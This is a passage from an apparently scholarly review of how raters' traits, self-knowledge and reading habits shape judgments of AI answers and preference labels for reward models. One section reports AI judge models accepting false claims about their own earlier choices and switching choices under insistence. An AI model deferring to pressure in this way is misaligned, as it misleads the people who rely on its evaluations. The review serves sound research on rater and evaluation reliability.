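Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, provide the best evidence on how scores on a thinking-style questionnaire relate to people's judgments of AI answers. They showed each of 599 US adults 18 general-knowledge questions with answers from an AI system. The researchers had used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to prepare a true and a false answer to each question in advance, so that topic wouldn't affect the comparison. Each participant saw only one response per question.

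One group saw nine true and nine false answers. For the other four groups, the system refused to answer either two or four questions, with or without giving a reason such as conflicting information. After completing a six-item closure questionnaire, participants rated the accuracy of each answer and their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5, then rated the system as a whole.

People with a higher need for closure distinguished less between true and false answers. A line fitted to the data predicts that someone with an average score would rate true answers 0.82 points higher for accuracy than false ones. The predicted gap is 0.93 for someone one standard deviation below average and 0.72 for someone one standard deviation above. The test statistics imply that need for closure accounts for about 1.4% of the variation between people in the size of this gap, a correlation of roughly 0.12.

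This looks like a cognitive difference, since a rater who mistakes a false answer for a true one would probably change the rating after learning the facts. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people who want closure rely more on mental shortcuts. But the narrower gap could come from trusting false answers more, doubting true answers more, or both. The analysis they describe also doesn't adjust for education or general knowledge, either of which might be related to need for closure.

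People with a high need for closure also gave the system that never refused a higher overall rating. Their rating was 0.41 points (a little over 40% of a standard deviation) above their average for the four systems that sometimes refused. People with an average or low need for closure showed no clear difference.

That preference may not be a mistake. The refusals replaced equal numbers of true and false answers, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group, and a system that refused gave seven or eight true answers instead of nine. Nahar and colleagues found that participants did not rate the answers of systems that refused as more accurate, and conclude that users don't automatically recognise caution as discernment. But the participants were right, because the refusals in this experiment did not separate true answers from false ones.

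Need for closure made almost no difference to how much people preferred an answer to a refusal. Satisfaction was higher with answers than with refusals by 1.96 points at low need for closure, 1.94 at average and 1.93 at high. Even false answers satisfied people more than refusals did, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Nahar and colleagues warn that preference training could therefore train a model to give unreliable answers instead of refusing. If so, hiring raters who are comfortable with uncertainty would not fix the problem, because people with a low need for closure preferred answers about as strongly as others did.

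Wording mattered more than this trait did. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when the system refused twice, but when it refused four times, the increase was small and could have been due to chance. In all these ratings, people judged one response at a time, and they might judge a false answer differently if they saw an honest refusal beside it.

### Traits and judgments of harm

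The PluriHarms dataset, which Ghafouri and colleagues used to study inconsistent ratings, contains much more information about each rater. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) told the 100 raters to imagine that the AI system gave a helpful and accurate reply to each of the 150 requests, so they judged requests rather than answers. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline requests.

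They also recorded ten demographic characteristics and 21 psychological scores, covering life values, moral concerns, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI. None of these tested reasoning. A four-item questionnaire on intellect and imagination came closest to measuring cognitive style.

Li and colleagues then used a statistical procedure to reduce the 21 psychological scores to three factors, which they describe as "weakly interpretable". One factor combined concern about harm and fairness with empathy, imagination and knowledge of AI, so if it predicts a rating, we can't tell whether the rater's values or way of thinking is responsible.

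Features of the requests, such as whether they involved self-harm or crime, explained 27.3% of the variance in harm ratings. The raters' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis also included interactions between traits, such as education combined with empathy. Raters who had experienced more online abuse or used social media more tended to give higher ratings, while those who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones.

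Total variance is a strict standard for judging how much traits explain. Much of it comes from the requests themselves, since nearly everyone rates a request for a bomb plan as more harmful than one for help with a CV. Some is occasion noise, which lasting traits can't be expected to predict. A trait also has the same value for all 150 of a person's ratings, so on its own it can explain only how harshly that person rates overall. If this rater part made up 10% of the variance, as in the earlier worked example, 2.3% would be almost a quarter of what traits could explain on their own. Li and colleagues similarly say that their design limits the figure.

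The 6.9% figure, on the other hand, is probably too high. Thirteen traits and factors form 78 pairs, so the researchers had up to 91 possible predictors for 100 people. The final model used 24. By chance, 24 random predictors would explain about 24% of the differences between 100 people's average ratings, and picking the best from a longer list raises that further. The models the researchers describe also allow for differences between requests but not for remaining differences between raters. This treats one person's 150 ratings as more independent than they are, which makes the traits look more statistically reliable.

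Both percentages describe how severely people rate overall, and that severity cancels out when a person compares two answers. A trait can affect a comparison only if it changes the person's reaction to some kinds of content more than others.

Li and colleagues found small effects of this kind. For example, people who put more weight on authority and power, relative to concern for everyone's welfare, reacted more strongly to sexual content and less strongly to harm to children. The largest effect changed a rating by 0.036 standard deviations when both the trait and the content feature rose by one standard deviation. If all 21 reported effects were independent, together they would account for about 1.3% of the total variance.

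Individual patterns in the ratings seem to be larger than this. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests, it predicted their ratings of the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points out of 100. When it was given the group's average ratings, the error was about 25. Some of that improvement comes from learning how severely the person rates, but it also suggests people have habits that a list of traits may miss. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the traits didn't predict how inconsistent people were, either.

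### From a rater's abilities to a trained model

*From Lexicons to Large Language Models*, a study in the journal *Information Systems Research*, examined how raters' traits affect the models trained on their labels. The researchers analysed data from 571 people, who each labelled four tweets for resilience, four sentences from company earnings calls for empathy, and four excerpts from financial news for positive or negative sentiment. They measured whether each label matched that of trained experts, and 66% did.

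Unlike a preference, this outcome treats one answer as correct. This is useful here because a difference in values is less likely to explain why someone fails to match an agreed definition. But the experts can also be wrong, and a person who interprets "empathy" differently will appear inaccurate.

The study's measure of "cognitive ability" was a short questionnaire designed for people with neurological disorders. Questionnaires of this kind ask how often people have recently had problems such as trouble concentrating or having to reread things. The emotional intelligence scale also relied on people's descriptions of themselves, so neither measure is a test of ability.

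The effects were moderate and depended on the task. With the overall match rate of 66% as the baseline, a person whose self-reported thinking was one standard deviation better would match the experts on about 72% of the resilience texts and 73% of the empathy texts. Self-reported thinking had no clear effect on judging whether news was positive or negative. Higher emotional intelligence raised the match rate to about 71% for the news but lowered it to 58% for empathy.

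The researchers also asked people to highlight the words that influenced them. People with higher emotional intelligence seemed to mistake apologies, thanks and expressions of concern for real empathy, while the experts looked for signs of taking another person's perspective. This resembles the cognitive differences where raters notice different words or interpret the same words differently. It also shows why a trait that sounds useful can make labels less accurate.

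Temporary mood had an effect of similar size. People whose mood was one standard deviation better would match the experts on only about 59% of the resilience texts. Because the ability questionnaire covers recent problems, its scores may reflect a bad week as well as a lasting trait, and a single session can't separate the two.

The researchers then trained language models to classify texts, using labels from different groups of people. They measured performance as the chance that a model would rank a text with the relevant quality above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

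| Who labelled the training texts | Resilience | Empathy | Positive or negative news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| People above the median on the relevant trait | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| People below the median on the relevant trait | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.97 |

The relevant trait was self-reported cognitive ability for the resilience task, emotional intelligence for the news task, and both for the empathy task. The empathy result is odd because higher emotional intelligence was associated with less accurate labels on that task, so the combined group's advantage may come from cognitive ability.

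Careless participants could also account for some of these differences. A person who clicks through a survey will produce poor labels and unreliable questionnaire scores, which can create a link between the two. The researchers removed people who failed attention checks or finished unusually fast, but these checks don't catch everyone. Even so, the table shows that differences between labellers can affect the models trained on their labels. These models learned to classify texts by an agreed definition, and a reward model trained on preferences might respond differently.

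### Moral values and offensive language

One way to judge whether these effects of thinking style are small is to compare them with the effects of values measured directly. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of social media comments. Each person rated 40 comments in English and completed a questionnaire on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity.

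The researchers sorted participants into six groups whose members had similar moral values, and separately into eight world regions. For each group, they divided how well its members agreed with one another by how well they agreed with people outside it. A ratio above 1 means the group has a somewhat distinct view.

Region predicted who agreed with whom more reliably than moral values did. The ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with outsiders was clearly above 1 in six of the eight regions, where it ranged from 1.15 to 1.36. It was clearly above 1 in only one of the six moral groups, though that group's ratio of 1.46 was the highest of all. Another moral group had a ratio of 0.75, so its members agreed with outsiders more than with one another.

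Xu and Jurgens write in their survey that moral values affect judgments of offensiveness more than geography does, citing 2024 work by Davani and colleagues. The group comparison in *D3CODE* doesn't show that moral values have the larger effect, though another analysis might. *D3CODE* also describes its most cohesive moral group inconsistently, once as agreeing more with the moral statements and once as agreeing less, so what the group's members share is unclear.

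Agreement was low throughout, ranging from 0.07 to 0.18 within groups on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People with similar moral questionnaire scores still disagreed about most comments, partly because half of the comments were chosen for being controversial. Questionnaires about values, like those about thinking style, therefore leave most disagreement unexplained, and we can't assume that cognitive differences explain the rest.

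Davani and colleagues also let participants say that they didn't understand a comment. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the region that includes China. The first group may have been more willing to admit confusion, or more aware of slang and references they couldn't place, since it would be surprising if people in mostly English-speaking countries understood English comments less well. The researchers removed these responses before comparing the groups, but the data still included responses from people who misunderstood a comment and either didn't realise it or didn't say so.

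### Personality and strong reactions

Other researchers have used personality questionnaires, most often ones that measure the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism, and openness or intellect. These traits describe broad patterns of behaviour and feeling, and are less closely related to reasoning than what the reflection test measures.

In *Capturing Human Perspectives in NLP*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Kanclerz and colleagues asked 40 people to rate Polish internet comments on 26 scales, including joy, anger, trust and offensiveness. Each person rated about 790 comments. For each scale, the researchers calculated how far each person's ratings typically differed from the group average. These differences were strongly related to the raters' agreeableness and conscientiousness for positive emotions, and somewhat less strongly for negative ones.

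Xu and Jurgens call this result "evaluative leniency", but the participants were reporting their own feelings, not grading anyone's work. Someone who feels more joy on reading a comment won't necessarily rate an AI answer higher. The study also compared five traits with 26 scales in only 40 people, and six or seven of those 130 correlations would be expected to look statistically significant by chance. In the same data, people with more health problems tended to find the texts less understandable. That is closer to a cognitive difference, but it may reflect how people felt at the time.

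*D3CODE* grouped people by values, while *Persona-E²* (2026) grouped readers by personality and compared their emotional reactions to news, social media posts and accounts of life experiences. Readers in the same personality group agreed more than readers from different groups in every setting tested. The researchers attribute this to a shared way of interpreting texts within each group, but the groups could equally understand an event the same way and feel differently about it.

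Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Matters*, studied judgments of AI systems directly. They assigned 32 students to use either GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 for four tasks, including analysing data and writing a poem. A questionnaire had sorted the students into four personality types of eight students each. "Rationals" rated GPT-4 higher than Claude (4.3 vs 3.7 out of 5), while "Idealists" rated Claude higher (4.4 vs 3.6). The researchers report these differences as 1.31 and 1.44 standard deviations, which would be very large.

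This is weak evidence. Each student used only one model, so nobody expressed a preference between the two. Every comparison is therefore between four people and four others, and one enthusiastic or frustrated student can change an average substantially. If the reported effects are based on each student's average rating, their 95% margins of error are about 1.5 standard deviations either way, which is wide enough to include no difference. The two other types showed smaller or mixed differences. The questionnaire also assigns each person to one of four types, although personality varies along a spectrum, as Yunusov and colleagues acknowledge.

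Abukar, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, used a stronger design with a similarly small sample. Each of 26 participants tried outgoing, methodical and neutral versions of the same model. The tasks were planning a trip, choosing a phone and checking a claim about a detox diet. The combination of task and assistant style had the strongest effect on trust, and no style was best for every task. A rater's apparent preference for a style could therefore change with the mix of requests the rater receives.

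### How large the links are

The studies measure such different outcomes that their effects can't be put on one exact scale. The table gives each effect in the form that is easiest to understand. The percentages for the labelling study are calculated from its reported coefficients.

| Study | People | Trait | Judgment | Size of the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | 599 | Need for closure | Accuracy of true answers compared with false ones | Gap of 0.93 points at low need for closure, 0.72 at high |
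| Nahar and colleagues | 599 | Need for closure | Overall rating of systems that do or don't refuse | 0.41 points in favour of never refusing at high need for closure; no clear difference at low or average |
| Nahar and colleagues | 599 | Need for closure | Satisfaction with answers compared with refusals | No clear effect (1.96 points at low, 1.93 at high) |
| Li and colleagues | 100 | Demographics, values, empathy and others | Harmfulness of requests | 2.3% of total variance; 6.9% with interactions between traits |
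| *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* | 571 | Self-reported cognitive ability | Matching experts on resilience | From 66% to about 72% for one standard deviation |
| *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* | 571 | Self-reported emotional intelligence | Matching experts on empathy | From 66% to about 58% for one standard deviation |
| Davani and colleagues | 4,309 | Moral values | Offensiveness of comments | Agreement within groups 0.75 to 1.46 times agreement with outsiders |
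| Yunusov and colleagues | 32 | Personality type | Helpfulness of two models | 1.31 and 1.44 standard deviations, with very wide margins of error |

The largest effects come from the smallest study, which often happens when chance plays a large part. In the larger studies, judgments vary at most modestly with a single questionnaire score, so a developer who knew a rater's need for closure could predict very little about that rater's next vote.

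Short questionnaires and noisy judgments make real links look weaker. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The closure questionnaire had a reliability of 0.76. If each person's true–false gap had a reliability of 0.5, which is only a guess, the correlation of 0.12 would correspond to a true one of about 0.19, which is still small. Errors can also inflate a link, since someone who tends to choose the ends of rating scales will do so in both the questionnaire and the judgments.

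A weak link with one trait also doesn't show that cognitive differences are small overall. Two people with the same need for closure can still interpret "helpful" differently or notice different lines in a medical answer, and no general questionnaire would record these differences. The studies of moral dilemmas measured reasoning with puzzles but involved no AI answers. The studies of AI answers and requests used questionnaires, and none of them both tested how well raters reason and then asked them to choose between two answers.

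## Experiments on whether raters know why they chose

Developers can ask raters why they made a choice, and some datasets include a written reason with each label. These reasons explain a disagreement only if people know why they chose as they did, and psychologists have doubted this since the 1970s.

### Stockings and a passage from a novel

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) ran what looked like a consumer survey, asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

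Another of their studies is closer to rating text. They gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted much the same effect, so having read the full passage apparently gave people no better idea of what had moved them.

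Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it. These explanations are correct when the real cause is obvious and plausible, but often wrong otherwise. If this holds for raters, they should readily cite accuracy or clarity but seldom mention an answer's length or its place on the screen.

People may reverse cause and effect when they explain their judgments. Students who watched a teacher behave coldly found his accent and appearance more irritating than did students who saw the same man behave warmly. Those who saw him behave coldly said these features had made them dislike him, but only his manner differed between the two versions. A rater might likewise like an answer's tone, judge the answer more accurate as a result, and then give accuracy as the reason for choosing it.

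Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The stockings study also shows only that position affected the group's choices, not which shoppers it affected, because some of those who chose the right-most pair would have chosen it anyway.

### Swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to test individual explanations in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it.

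People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time to choose and two dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27%. The researchers called this choice blindness.

The explanations for swapped choices were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real ones. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, which can't have been reasons for the choice. Others fitted only the face the person had originally chosen, such as a comment about a smile from someone holding a picture of a solemn woman.

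### Swapped AI answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the test with AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data. For half of the pairs, they then saw one answer on a second page and were asked to write a reason for their choice. In four of these ten cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

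Raters flagged 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 raters flagged none. Nine of those 39 described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. Wu sorted the 200 explanations into four groups.

| Type of explanation | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detected: the rater objects to the swap | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Recall: the reason fits the answer the rater chose | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen answer gave |
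| Accepted: the reason fits the answer the rater rejected | 42 (21%) | Praise for a list of steps that only the rejected answer had |
| Generic: the reason could fit either | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

In one of the accepted cases, the user asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The rater chose an answer that explained the connection with Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

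The 91% undetected figure makes raters' self-knowledge look worse than it is. Of the 111 unflagged explanations that were specific enough to trace, 69 (62%) fitted the answer the rater had originally chosen. The other 42, classed as accepted, are better evidence that people invent reasons. But even these raters may have had a good reason at first, forgotten which answer they chose, and then listed the strengths of the one in front of them. The sorting is also somewhat uncertain, because AI models did most of it and a second round of checks moved 13 explanations out of the accepted group.

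### AI judges and reversed labels

Wu also tested 15 AI models as judges. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice, then received a message calmly attributing the opposite choice to it. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Unlike the human raters, the models could look up what they had chosen, because their original replies were still in the conversation.

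When the first reply contained only a choice and no reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that detection relies on shallow text matching, but six models caught nearly every false claim with or without their earlier reasons. When the message described their choice correctly but insisted that the other answer was much better, the median model switched 91% of the time. This is deference, and doesn't mean that the models had lost track of their choices. All 15 models tested are older than the leading models of late 2026, so these rates may not apply to current judges.

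In a third experiment, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's data and trained reward models on the result. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Accuracy on untouched test pairs barely changed, falling 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed. A developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss the shrinking score gap.

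The Bradley–Terry formula explains much of this. In the earlier example of a 70–30 vote, with its fitted gap of 0.85, reversing 20% of the labels reduces A's share to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% and the gap to 0.49, but A still scores higher. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it holds up until there are too many errors for the amount of data. When half the labels are reversed, they no longer carry any information about which answer raters preferred. The reward model trained on those labels did no better than chance at picking the best of up to 64 answers, although the scores it gave to the winners kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

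Reversing labels did more harm when the two answers had similar scores. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the small reward model's ranking flipped in 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random (44%). Wu argues that this matters because choice blindness should be most common when preferences are weak. But a rater with no preference would pick the worse answer only about half the time, while Wu reversed every label in the group.

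The experiment with human raters also doesn't show that any labels were wrong, because the swap came after raters had voted and normal preference collection doesn't involve swaps. Wu notes that the raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which could reflect unstable votes or lasting disagreement between raters.

### Why people let a swap pass

A rater who says nothing about a swap may have had only a weak preference, forgotten the choice, trusted the page over their memory, or noticed and kept quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, to look for swaps that people noticed but didn't report. In their first experiment, 41 people each chose between two colour photographs 30 times, and the computer swapped the result eight times.

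Participants reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants identified about 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported, and rarely mistook a normal trial for a swapped one. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't report. Nine of the ten people who reported no swaps as they happened said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Most of those who reported only some swaps had at first thought they had pressed the wrong key. People were also more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their choice, so weak preferences seem to be part of the reason some swaps went unreported.

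Memory matters too. In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported.

People who have just learned about the swaps can partly guess where they were, so Grassi and colleagues overstate their evidence of silent detection when they call it conclusive. But other studies have found a similar gap between noticing a swap and reporting it. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* tested 32 people in Singapore. Twelve reported at least one swap at the time, and another 12 mentioned a problem only afterwards. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, the adolescents' detection rate was about 10% at the time and over 50% afterwards.

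Paid raters may have an extra reason to stay quiet. Wu recruited only people with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks, and someone who depends on good ratings may not want to tell a client that the page is wrong. Wu argues that this makes no practical difference, since a rater who doesn't object leaves the same record whether or not they noticed the swap. But it matters a lot for conclusions about introspection, because a rater who silently notices the swap still knows which answer they chose.

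People can also know which option they chose without knowing why, as the shoppers did with the stockings. A rater could catch all four swaps and still not realise that they chose the longer answer each time because of its length.

### Is self-knowledge a lasting trait?

If some raters consistently understand their own choices better than others do, that is a cognitive difference in its own right. The closest research concerns metacognition, here meaning how well people's confidence tracks whether they are right. (Disputes over reports of mental imagery raise a related problem, but there nobody can check the answers.)

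A common measure, the M-Ratio, is meta-d′ divided by d′. Here d′ is how well a person can tell the right option from the wrong one, and meta-d′ is the d′ that their confidence ratings imply. Someone with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1 has an M-Ratio of 0.5, because their confidence reflects half the sensitivity that their choices do. Dividing by d′ is meant to keep people from scoring higher just because they are good at the task.

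Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, examined the M-Ratio and 16 other measures. Within a single dataset, the measures looked reliable with samples of 100 trials, where scores from odd and even trials correlated at 0.86 on average, but with 50 trials the correlation was only 0.42. Scores from different days agreed much less. For 70 people tested on six days, the day-to-day reliability of the M-Ratio was 0.16 with 50 trials and 0.42 with 400, while that of their average confidence was above 0.86. It is therefore much easier to measure how confident a rater tends to be than how far to trust that confidence.

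With a reliability of 0.42 on each of two tasks, even a perfectly general ability would produce a correlation of only 0.42 between them.

*Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (Lund, Correa and colleagues, 2025) compared people's metacognition in visual perception, memory and general knowledge. Correlations between different tasks reached about 0.4, which means the tasks shared up to 15–20% of their variance. The researchers see this as support for a general ability. But the lowest correlation was between two very similar quizzes, one about nutrition and the other about the world economy. A rater who can tell when to doubt their judgment of medical answers may therefore be unable to do so with legal answers.

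These tasks have correct answers, which preferences usually don't. In *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making*, Plate, Govil and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by treating confidence as a person's estimate of how likely they are to make the same choice again. They had 128 people, recruited online, choose between smaller payments now and larger ones later, and between safe payments and lotteries. After each choice, participants rated their confidence that it reflected their true preference.

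Metacognitive ability correlated at 0.58 between the two tasks, with a plausible range of 0.29 to 0.80. It carried over only weakly to judging the tilt of a striped pattern, with substantial evidence of a link in one of four comparisons between money and perception tasks. Plate and colleagues call the ability trait-like, but a correlation between tasks doesn't show that the ability lasts from month to month.

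People probably differ somewhat in how well they can judge their own choices, especially across similar tasks. None of these studies involved AI answers, and all measured whether people know how confident to be in their choices. A rater might correctly predict that they would choose answer A again and still be wrong about what they liked about it.

### The 11 who noticed

The 11 raters who flagged a swap in Wu's experiment may have been more self-aware than the other 39, although Wu describes the effect as uniform across raters. If every rater had had the same 9% chance of flagging each swap, about 34 of the 50 would have missed all four, since 0.91⁴ is 0.69, but 39 did. The probability that all 18 detections would come from so few raters by luck is well under 1%.

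Suspicion could explain the clustering even if raters don't differ in any lasting way. Johansson and colleagues found that people become more watchful once they have caught a swap, and recommend discarding everything after the first detection. Applying that rule here would leave each of the 11 with one detection, so the data couldn't show whether they would have caught a second swap if the first hadn't put them on guard.

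Four trials are also too few to estimate any one rater's detection rate precisely. A rater who flagged one of four swaps could have a true detection rate anywhere from under 1% to 81%, and one who flagged none could have a rate as high as 60%. Each rater received 20 pairs drawn at random from 300, so raters saw different swaps, and some would have been easier to spot. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, for example, people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% of those between sad ones.

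More swaps per person wouldn't solve this, since raters would soon expect them. It would be better to ask raters how sure they are that they would make the same choice again, then repeat the comparisons on another day. Rahnev's results suggest using at least 100 comparisons per person, and many more to get scores that stay consistent from one day to the next.

### What written reasons can't separate

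A rater who prefers the short headache answer might write, "A is clear and gets to the point." She could write this just as naturally if she had weighed both answers in full, missed the line about a stiff neck, or picked A because of its position on the screen and then looked for a respectable reason.

Written reasons probably make disagreements look more like value differences than they are, because a rater can't report a line she didn't notice but can always say that she prefers clear answers. If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people draw on shared ideas of what makes a good reason, raters who chose for different reasons may also write similar explanations. Conversely, two raters swayed by the same feature may explain themselves differently because only one of them is aware of it.

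More detailed explanations don't necessarily avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues studied how people explain labels and measured, among other things, how often the explanations reuse words from the text. Reused words may not show what a rater relied on. The rater in the Lucifer case repeated the claim about "the brightest object in the sky", which came from the answer they had rejected.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and compared how they said they had chosen with the process that a model inferred from their choices. A developer can similarly check whether a rater who cites accuracy votes for the more accurate answer across many pairs. But her votes wouldn't show whether she had noticed a medical warning and dismissed it or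 had missed it.

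## Recording how raters read and changing the conditions of their work

A record of how a rater read the long headache answer could at least show whether she reached the line about a stiff neck. Researchers have begun to collect such records from people who compare AI answers. Others have changed what raters know or believe to see whether their judgments change.

### Reading through a small window

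In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked reading without special equipment by blurring all the text on the screen. Moving the mouse over a passage made it readable, and software recorded which words each person uncovered and for how long. The 300 participants, recruited online, each compared ten pairs of answers from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs, each judged by three people.

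In 54% of trials, raters went back to the request or one of the answers. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%. They also skipped many words, which clustered near the ends of answers, especially rejected ones. The warning in the headache example comes near the end of its answer.

Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers. The raters who disagreed also made slightly more moves between sections (2.56, compared with 2.42) and read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315). De Langis and colleagues suggest that re-reading indicates careful review and going back and forth indicates indecision.

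These links are weak. With three raters per item, there are about 3,000 pairs of raters. If the test for re-reading used all of them, its result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. The pairs overlap, because each rater belongs to two of the three pairs for an item, so the results are less certain than the reported statistics imply.

Raters who agreed and those who disagreed uncovered almost the same share of the words (58% and 57%), and the researchers conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality. But two raters who both skip the end of an answer will miss the same warning and agree. A rater can also read nearly everything and miss the one line that matters, which would barely change the share of words uncovered.

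A rater may pause for a long time on a passage for several reasons. In one case, a user asked for flavourings to mix into beef patties. A rater lingered on one answer's odd claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, then chose that answer. The claim may have amused or confused the rater, or it may have had nothing to do with the choice.

### Rater or item?

Long paths and slow reading could be habits of particular people, which would be a cognitive difference, or anyone's response to a hard choice. De Langis and colleagues infer individual differences because most people re-read in some of their ten trials, and few in all or none. But chance would produce the same pattern. If everyone had a 54% chance of re-reading on each trial, over 99% of people would re-read in two to nine trials. Habits would produce a wider spread, with more people close to zero or ten.

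The dataset allows a better test, because each rater judged several items and each item had several raters. A statistical model could estimate

log-odds of re-reading = average + rater + item

and compare how much the rater and item parts vary. Path length allows a simpler check. If the best predictor of a person's path on one item is that person's paths on the other nine, path length is a habit. If the best predictor is the paths of the two other people who judged the same item, the item is responsible.

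The link between moves and disagreement should be analyzed the same way. If disagreement mostly occurs on items where raters make more moves than they usually do, such as four instead of two, the likely cause is a hard choice. If raters who always make four moves disagree with others even on easy items, reading style is a better explanation. The researchers report neither analysis. Any reading habit found this way would still need a retest on another day, because the data come from a single session.

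*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study in which 30 people each chose between the images in 60 AI-generated pairs. People divided their gaze evenly at first, then shifted it towards their eventual choice in the last second. Nearly everyone showed this shift, though its size varied considerably between people. People also switched between the images more often when they were unsure (0.38 times per second) than when they were confident (0.31). The comparison allowed for each person's usual rate, so the extra switching seems to reflect doubt about a particular pair. Going back and forth between text answers may also reflect such doubt.

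Personal style may matter more for text. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams and mouse movements to follow 59 online workers as they read chatbots' answers to 1,336 questions. The researchers grouped the reading records by whether the worker read steadily to the end, stopped partway and went back, or barely read at all. One person's records could fall into different groups, since someone could read steadily on one question and skim on the next.

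Gaze and mouse data raised the accuracy of predicting people's choices from 55% to 64%. Adding an input that identified which of the five most active users was voting didn't help. This is only weak evidence against personal differences, because 695 comparisons provide little data for learning any one person's habits, and the gaze and mouse data may already reflect those habits.

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 24 people who read and compared AI answers. Where several people read the same text, the researchers averaged their measurements to reduce individual differences. Averaging gives a clearer picture of typical reading but removes the variation that could reveal cognitive differences.

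### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Raters may linger on an answer because they already like it, so records of how they read can't show what causes a choice. Experiments can test for causes by changing something for some raters and not for others. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) changed raters' beliefs about the AI system they were helping to train, a self-driving car in a simulator.

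These beliefs matter because a vote for a piece of driving helps train the car to imitate it, which the car may be unable to do. In one of their examples, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long detour. Suppose two raters watch the same driving and both value a trip along the cliff at 10, the detour at 6, and a fall at −100. A rater who puts the chance of a fall at 1% values the cliff road at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 and prefers it. A rater who puts the chance at 10% values it at −1 and prefers the detour.

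In the experiment, one group first watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in every clip, but faster in one clip of each pair and more cautiously in the other. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group.

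People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The difference was modest. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would be more cautious about two times in three. Neither group differed clearly from the people who saw no video, so we can't tell which video had the effect.

The researchers used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The videos may have influenced which questions people felt sure about, so the groups' averages may be based partly on different questions.

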